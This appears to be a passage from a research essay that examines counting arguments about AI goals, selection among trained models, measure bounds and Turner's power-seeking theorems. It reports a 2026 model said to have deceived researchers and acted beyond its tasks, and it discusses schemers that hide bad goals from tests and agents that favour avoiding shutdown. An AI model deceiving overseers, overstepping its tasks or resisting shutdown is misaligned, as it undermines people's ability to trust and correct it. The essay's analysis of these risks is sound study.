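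Once the data and settings can vary, the probabilities can change a lot. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes changed what the agent pursued. Suppose a company is choosing between two data mixtures, and one leads to a bad goal in 1% of runs while the other does so in 40%. If the company is equally likely to choose either, the overall probability of a bad goal is 20.5%. If it is nine times as likely to choose the safer mixture, the probability falls to 4.9%. An employee might have good evidence about that choice. An outsider who gives the mixtures equal weight for lack of information is using the principle of indifference again.

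A company's earlier models provide more data, but they are not independent draws. They may share code, training data or pretrained weights, so a flaw in one is likely to appear in others. Finding no flaw in ten related models is therefore weaker evidence than finding none in ten unrelated ones.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million customers can check whether its predictions are right on average for smokers, runners and many other overlapping groups. There are too few of the largest training runs for that kind of check, and the first system of a new type is an individual case.

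It is unclear how to weight the models in a measure over all future advanced AI. We could weight them equally, by their number of users, or by the computing power they use. Suppose developers train 99 small research models and one model that a billion people use, and only the popular one has a bad goal. Then 1% of the models have the bad goal, but nearly all users are exposed to it.

The share of bad models may also be the wrong quantity to measure. If 100 developers each train one system, and each system independently has a 1% chance of a catastrophic goal, the expected share is 1%, but the probability that at least one system has such a goal is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Someone who fears that a single bad system could do irreversible harm should care about this probability, which depends on how many systems people build.

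Some claims about all future AI don't require weighting the possible training processes, because they cover every one. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges quotes and rejects a prediction that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", whatever training it receives. If every possible training process gives aligned preferences a probability below 1%, so does every weighted average of those processes. But such a claim is much harder to support than a claim about one process, and a single process that reliably produced aligned preferences would refute it.

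### Models that developers reject

Developers also decide which trained models anyone else will use. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its new model GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short on safety, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). According to a *Wall Street Journal* account summarized by Gangwar in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026), the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

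Released models are therefore not a random sample of training runs. An estimate of the rate of deceptive models based on OpenAI's public releases would leave this model out.

The effect of such selection depends on what the tests can detect. Suppose a company trains 100 models, of which 80 are fine, 15 openly deceive the testers and 5 hide a bad goal. If the tests reject the 15 and pass the rest, the share of bad models falls from 20% to 5.9%, which makes the released models much safer overall. But all 5 models that hide a bad goal pass, so their share rises slightly, from 5% to 5.9%.

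The company's response to a rejection also matters. If it changes only the seed and retrains until a model passes, that model is a random draw from the passing models of a single process. More often, engineers will change the data or the rewards to fix the fault. The next model comes from a different process, which exists only because the last model failed in a particular way. The change may remove the bad goal or teach the model to hide it.

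Gyges argues that this kind of step-by-step search makes the size of the space of minds irrelevant. The proteins that let us see red and green are about 96% similar, so evolution could easily turn one into the other, although assembling either from scratch by chance would be hopeless. Developers likewise start from existing models and data that people produced, and they can study each model before they build the next. Gyges grants that this could still go badly wrong if researchers greatly misjudge how far a step has taken them or how well they understand their existing models.

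A commenter in an online discussion of the space of minds was less confident in developers' ability to steer. The commenter argued that calculators from different companies all give 4 as the answer to 2 + 2 because the engineers know what they are aiming for, but nobody knows how to build a friendly AI, and developers would not find out when a design strayed from the ideal. The outcome would then depend on accidents such as bugs or the choice of training texts. The GPT-6.1 Astra case counts against the strong form of this view, since OpenAI did get feedback and acted on it. However, that feedback concerned visible misbehaviour, which a model with a well-hidden goal would not show.

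### When the run is specified

Suppose someone is about to start a particular training run. Once we specify the recipe, the hardware, the sources of randomness and the labelling rule, a bad goal has one definite probability, even if nobody can work it out. A commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* used this point against the comparison with Bertrand's chord. They argued that the paradox arises because the question doesn't specify how to sample the chord, whereas there is a fact about how AIs will come about, and we are just uncertain what it is.

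That is right about a specified run. For advanced AI in general, there will also be a fact about which runs take place, but a list of those runs is not a probability distribution over the runs that could have taken place. Developers don't pick designs with a random number generator, so we can only form opinions about what they will do.

The commenter thought that opinions were enough, because anyone willing to bet has a probability. Suppose someone whom the outcome cannot affect is offered a bet that wins them a billion dollars if superintelligent AI spares humanity and loses them one cent if it doesn't. Refusing seems absurd, and accepting implies a probability, but only that they put the chance of survival above about 1 in 100 billion.

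The post's author admitted to having some implied probabilities, but was reluctant to bet at close to even odds and more willing to bet at extreme ones, which suggests a range of probabilities rather than a single number. Betting odds can guide a decision, but two people with the same evidence can have different odds, so they do not show that the architecture and the training process supply a measure over all future AI.

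### Do all reasonable measures agree?

The main defence of the claim that most goals are unlike ours is that every reasonable measure gives about the same answer, so the choice of measure does not matter. The commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay who defended weighted counting accepted that one always needs some measure, but held that an AI would care about different things from humans under every measure that seemed reasonable or that anyone could define reasonably well.

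Another commenter asked why the same argument would not also rule out everything that neural networks already do well, in which case it would prove too much. No theory of what networks tend to learn predicts their success at image classification or speech synthesis. Language models tuned on English instructions can follow new kinds of instruction, including in other languages.

A defender would have to explain why goals are different. One possible reason is that developers notice and correct a bad image classifier, while a bad goal may show up only in situations that never arise during training. That answer is incomplete, because instruction-following in languages left out of the tuning also went unchecked, and it turned out well.

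*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* used Bertrand's chord to argue that "a random mind" means nothing until someone says how to draw it. In the May 2026 discussion of the post, the commenter who later proposed the bet replied that this only moves the problem up a level, since we could spread our uncertainty over many different spaces, and minds that value human happiness take up a large share of almost none of them. The post's author called this "a counting argument about counting arguments" and said it was open to the same objections as the original.

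The rejoinder works against the words "almost none", which need a measure over measures, but not against the claim that *every* measure in some clearly defined class gives human-friendly goals a small share. We can prove or disprove a claim about every member of a class without saying how large any part of the class is.

The commenter then used the example of the enormous transformer to argue that friendly networks would be a vanishingly small fraction of the weight settings that make it superintelligent. Anyone who wanted a distribution in which friendly AIs were common would have to build a lot of specific information into it.

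The post's author answered by analogy that legs are rare among the possible products of DNA but common among the products of evolution. The author concluded that nobody knows how hard it is to create a selection process that favours not killing us as reliably as evolution favours legs.

The analogy shows that an outcome can be rare among the possibilities and still be common in practice, but it gives no reason to think that training favours friendliness. Natural selection acts directly on whether legs work, since animals with useless legs tend to leave fewer offspring. Training tests only how a model behaves during training, when a schemer can behave as well as a friendly model.

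The specific information the commenter demands would have to raise their illustrative 1 in 10^9999 chance of a friendly network to near certainty, which takes about log₂(10^9999), or 33,000, bits. That is about 4 kilobytes, or roughly 700 words of plain text, and large language models train on trillions of tokens. The amount of information is therefore no obstacle, but it matters whether the information in the training data affects a model's goals or only its abilities.

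The two sides partly agreed. The commenter compared a counting argument to a diffuse, growing mole, which is worrying even before a doctor has examined it. The author agreed that counting arguments provide some evidence, but thought they should carry less weight the less the counted space resembles how developers actually train AI.

### How far one measure can limit another

A simple bound makes the defence precise. Let *P* and *Q* be two probability distributions over the same finite set of weight settings, and suppose that *Q* gives no setting more than *K* times the probability that *P* gives it. Adding up the settings in any set *A* then gives

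*Q*(*A*) ≤ *K* × *P*(*A*).

If *P* gives friendly goals a probability of one in a billion and *K* is 1,000, then *Q* gives them at most one in a million. If we call a measure reasonable when it stays within a factor of 1,000 of *P*, friendly goals are rare under every reasonable measure. But if *K* is a billion or more, the bound is at least 1, which every probability satisfies.

The bound can help with universal priors. If a 100-bit program translates between two machines, *K* is about 10^30, so a property with a share below 10^-40 on one machine has a share below 10^-10 on the other. In other cases, *K* depends on which measure we start from. In Bertrand's chord problem, choosing a chord by its midpoint at random makes no event more than twice as likely as choosing it by its distance from the center at random, but no finite *K* works in the other direction.

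Let *P* be the initialization distribution and *Q* the outcome distribution of training. The bound requires *K* to be at least *Q*(*A*)/*P*(*A*) for every set *A*, so *K* must be large if training reliably finds networks that are rare at initialization. Networks that fit the training data are an example. Gradient descent nearly always fits the 600 images, which random guessing would fit with a probability of 1 in 10^600, so *K* is at least about 10^600.

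For language models, *K* is probably far larger. If networks with a loss as low as Pythia 31M's are anywhere near as rare at initialization as the region around Pythia 31M itself, *K* has hundreds of millions of digits. The commenter's figure of 1 in 10^9999 no longer limits the outcome once *K* has 10,000 digits. *K* would still have more digits than that even if Scherlis and Belrose's exponent for Pythia were 10,000 times too large.

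So friendly networks could be astronomically rare among random networks but common among trained ones. They could also be as rare after training as before, because training could enormously raise the probability of other networks instead. The bound shows only that agreement among measures close to the initialization distribution is not, by itself, evidence about a distribution as far from it as the one training produces.

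### Counting only capable networks

A defender can reply that *K* is so large because training makes networks capable, and that capability is irrelevant. The commenter already accounted for this in the example by comparing friendly superintelligent networks with all superintelligent networks, not with every setting of the weights.

Let *C* be the set of capable networks. The bound also holds within *C*:

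*Q*(*A* given *C*) ≤ *K*₍C₎ × *P*(*A* given *C*).

*K*₍C₎ is the largest factor by which training raises a capable network's probability above its share of the capable volume. Suppose 1 in 10^1000 random networks is capable, and one in a million of the capable ones is friendly. If developers found capable networks by guess and check, the overall *K* would be 10^1000, but *K*₍C₎ would be 1. One in a million of their networks would still be friendly, so the defence succeeds in this case.

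Gradient descent can differ greatly from guess and check, even among networks that fit the same data. With 30 training images, for example, the two-valued networks that gradient descent found were extremely rare by volume. *K*₍C₎ was therefore very large in that experiment, if we replace "capable" with "fits the training images". Gradient descent's extra bias happened to favour good generalization. The experiment used tiny networks, and nobody knows whether a similar bias acts on goals or which goals it would favour.

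Training also selects for more than capability. A language model has to fit a particular body of human text and usually human feedback as well. Let *D* be the capable networks that also fit those data. Then

*P*(*A* given *D*) ≤ *P*(*A* given *C*) / *P*(*D* given *C*).

If one in a million capable networks is friendly and one in a billion fits the data, the right-hand side is 1,000, so the bound again allows any friendly share from 0 to 1 among the networks that fit.

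Gyges thinks it would be hard to create anything reasonably intelligent without giving it a lot of information about humans and their values, since that would mean leaving out all of language, for a start. If so, the set of all superintelligent weight settings is a poor guide to the ones developers will find. But a model can have this information without sharing those values. A schemer also needs it to work out how to please its trainers.

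This suggests a better version of the defence. If friendly models and schemers score equally well, perhaps training raises the probability of both by the same factor and so preserves the ratio of their volumes within *D*. That could be true, but it is a claim about how gradient descent works, and no survey of reasonable measures could establish it.

### Turner's permutation theorems

Turner tried to make "most goals" precise in another way, with theorems that rely on symmetry. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines agents that act perfectly on a reward function in a known environment, and which actions are best under most reward functions.

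Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrated the idea with the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. Let the three outcomes have values of 10, 5 and 0 in some order:

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
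| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Going right leads to two of the three outcomes, so it leads to the best one in four of the six orderings. The proof swaps values, as Krakovna and Kramar's does. For each ordering in which the ghost is best, swapping its value with the cherry's or the apple's gives two orderings that favour going right. These swaps all produce different orderings, so at least two orderings favour survival for each one that favours death.

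Turner and colleagues call the set of all rearrangements of a reward function its orbit. Their theorems cover every orbit, whatever numbers it contains, so nobody has to choose a distribution over the numbers, which avoids the problem of drawing uniformly from an unlimited set of reward lists. In many environments, an agent that stays switched on can reach many more final outcomes than one that is shut down. If the agent maximises its long-run average reward, most rearrangements in every orbit therefore favour avoiding shutdown there.

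Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* groups these results with Krakovna and Kramar's as attempts to formalize the idea that artificial agents are likely to seek power. A claim about what is likely requires probabilities, but the theorems count orderings. Turner and colleagues say in a footnote that their use of "most" weights every ordering in an orbit equally, although some may be more likely in practice. They add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but warn that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage a harmful pursuit of power.

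The bound with *K* shows how much this matters. In the Pac-Man case, two of the six orderings favour death. If designers choose no ordering more than twice as often as an equal draw would (*K* = 2), the probability that death is optimal is at most 2/3. At *K* = 3 the bound reaches 1, because designers could choose each of those two orderings half the time. With a million possible outcomes, only one ordering in a million puts shutdown first, but a programmer can choose such an ordering by giving shutdown the highest reward.

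Designers rarely want that, because they build agents to do things, and most tasks are easier for an agent that is still running. So the designers' aims, like the count, may well favor agents that avoid shutdown. This is a better reason for concern than the count alone, because it bears on which rewards people will choose.

Turner and Tadepalli showed that the agent does not have to act perfectly, as long as its decisions are retargetable. This means that rearranging some input, such as the reward function, can switch its choice from one set of outcomes to another. If every input that leads to set *A* has *n* rearrangements that lead to set *B*, and these never coincide, then at least *n* times as many inputs in each orbit lead to *B* as to *A*.

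A training process can be retargetable too. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that stays in the first room can collect only a key, while one that explores a few more rooms can also find a sword. If training can teach the agent to reach either item, the agent may stay in the first room when the key is worth more than the sword, but it will leave when the two rewards are swapped. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never learned to leave the room, so swapping the rewards made no difference. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be more retargetable.

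In that example, the network starts from a fixed initialization and only the reward varies. The theorem therefore counts versions of a recipe that differ in their rewards, and gives them equal weight. Weights for these versions depend on what developers decide to reward, not on the seed's random number generator.

When the second paper came out, Turner thought that it, unlike the first, might apply to realistic agents. He has since described himself as an expert on "irrelevant counting arguments", having written two papers of them. He thinks he spent thousands of hours on the theorems because he had assumed that reinforcement learning (training by reward) produces agents that try to maximize reward. He now thinks of reward mainly as a control on how strongly each experience changes the network, and sees the goals the network ends up with as a separate matter.

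A critic had raised a similar objection years earlier, arguing that the goals networks learn might differ greatly from the reward functions used to train them. For example, networks might be very good at learning to follow rules and very bad at learning to plan for consequences. The critic also thought that a randomly initialized network trained on a random reward function would probably get stuck before it formed any goals. Turner later conceded that it was misguided to think about optimal policies, the best ways of acting under a given reward function, as the critic had said.

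He still thinks the theorems have interesting implications for agents that choose plans by comparing their outcomes, such as how many diamonds each plan would yield. For such an agent, most rearrangements of its internal values would favour staying switched on. Turning that into a probability requires a distribution over the internal values that training produces, which the theorems do not provide.
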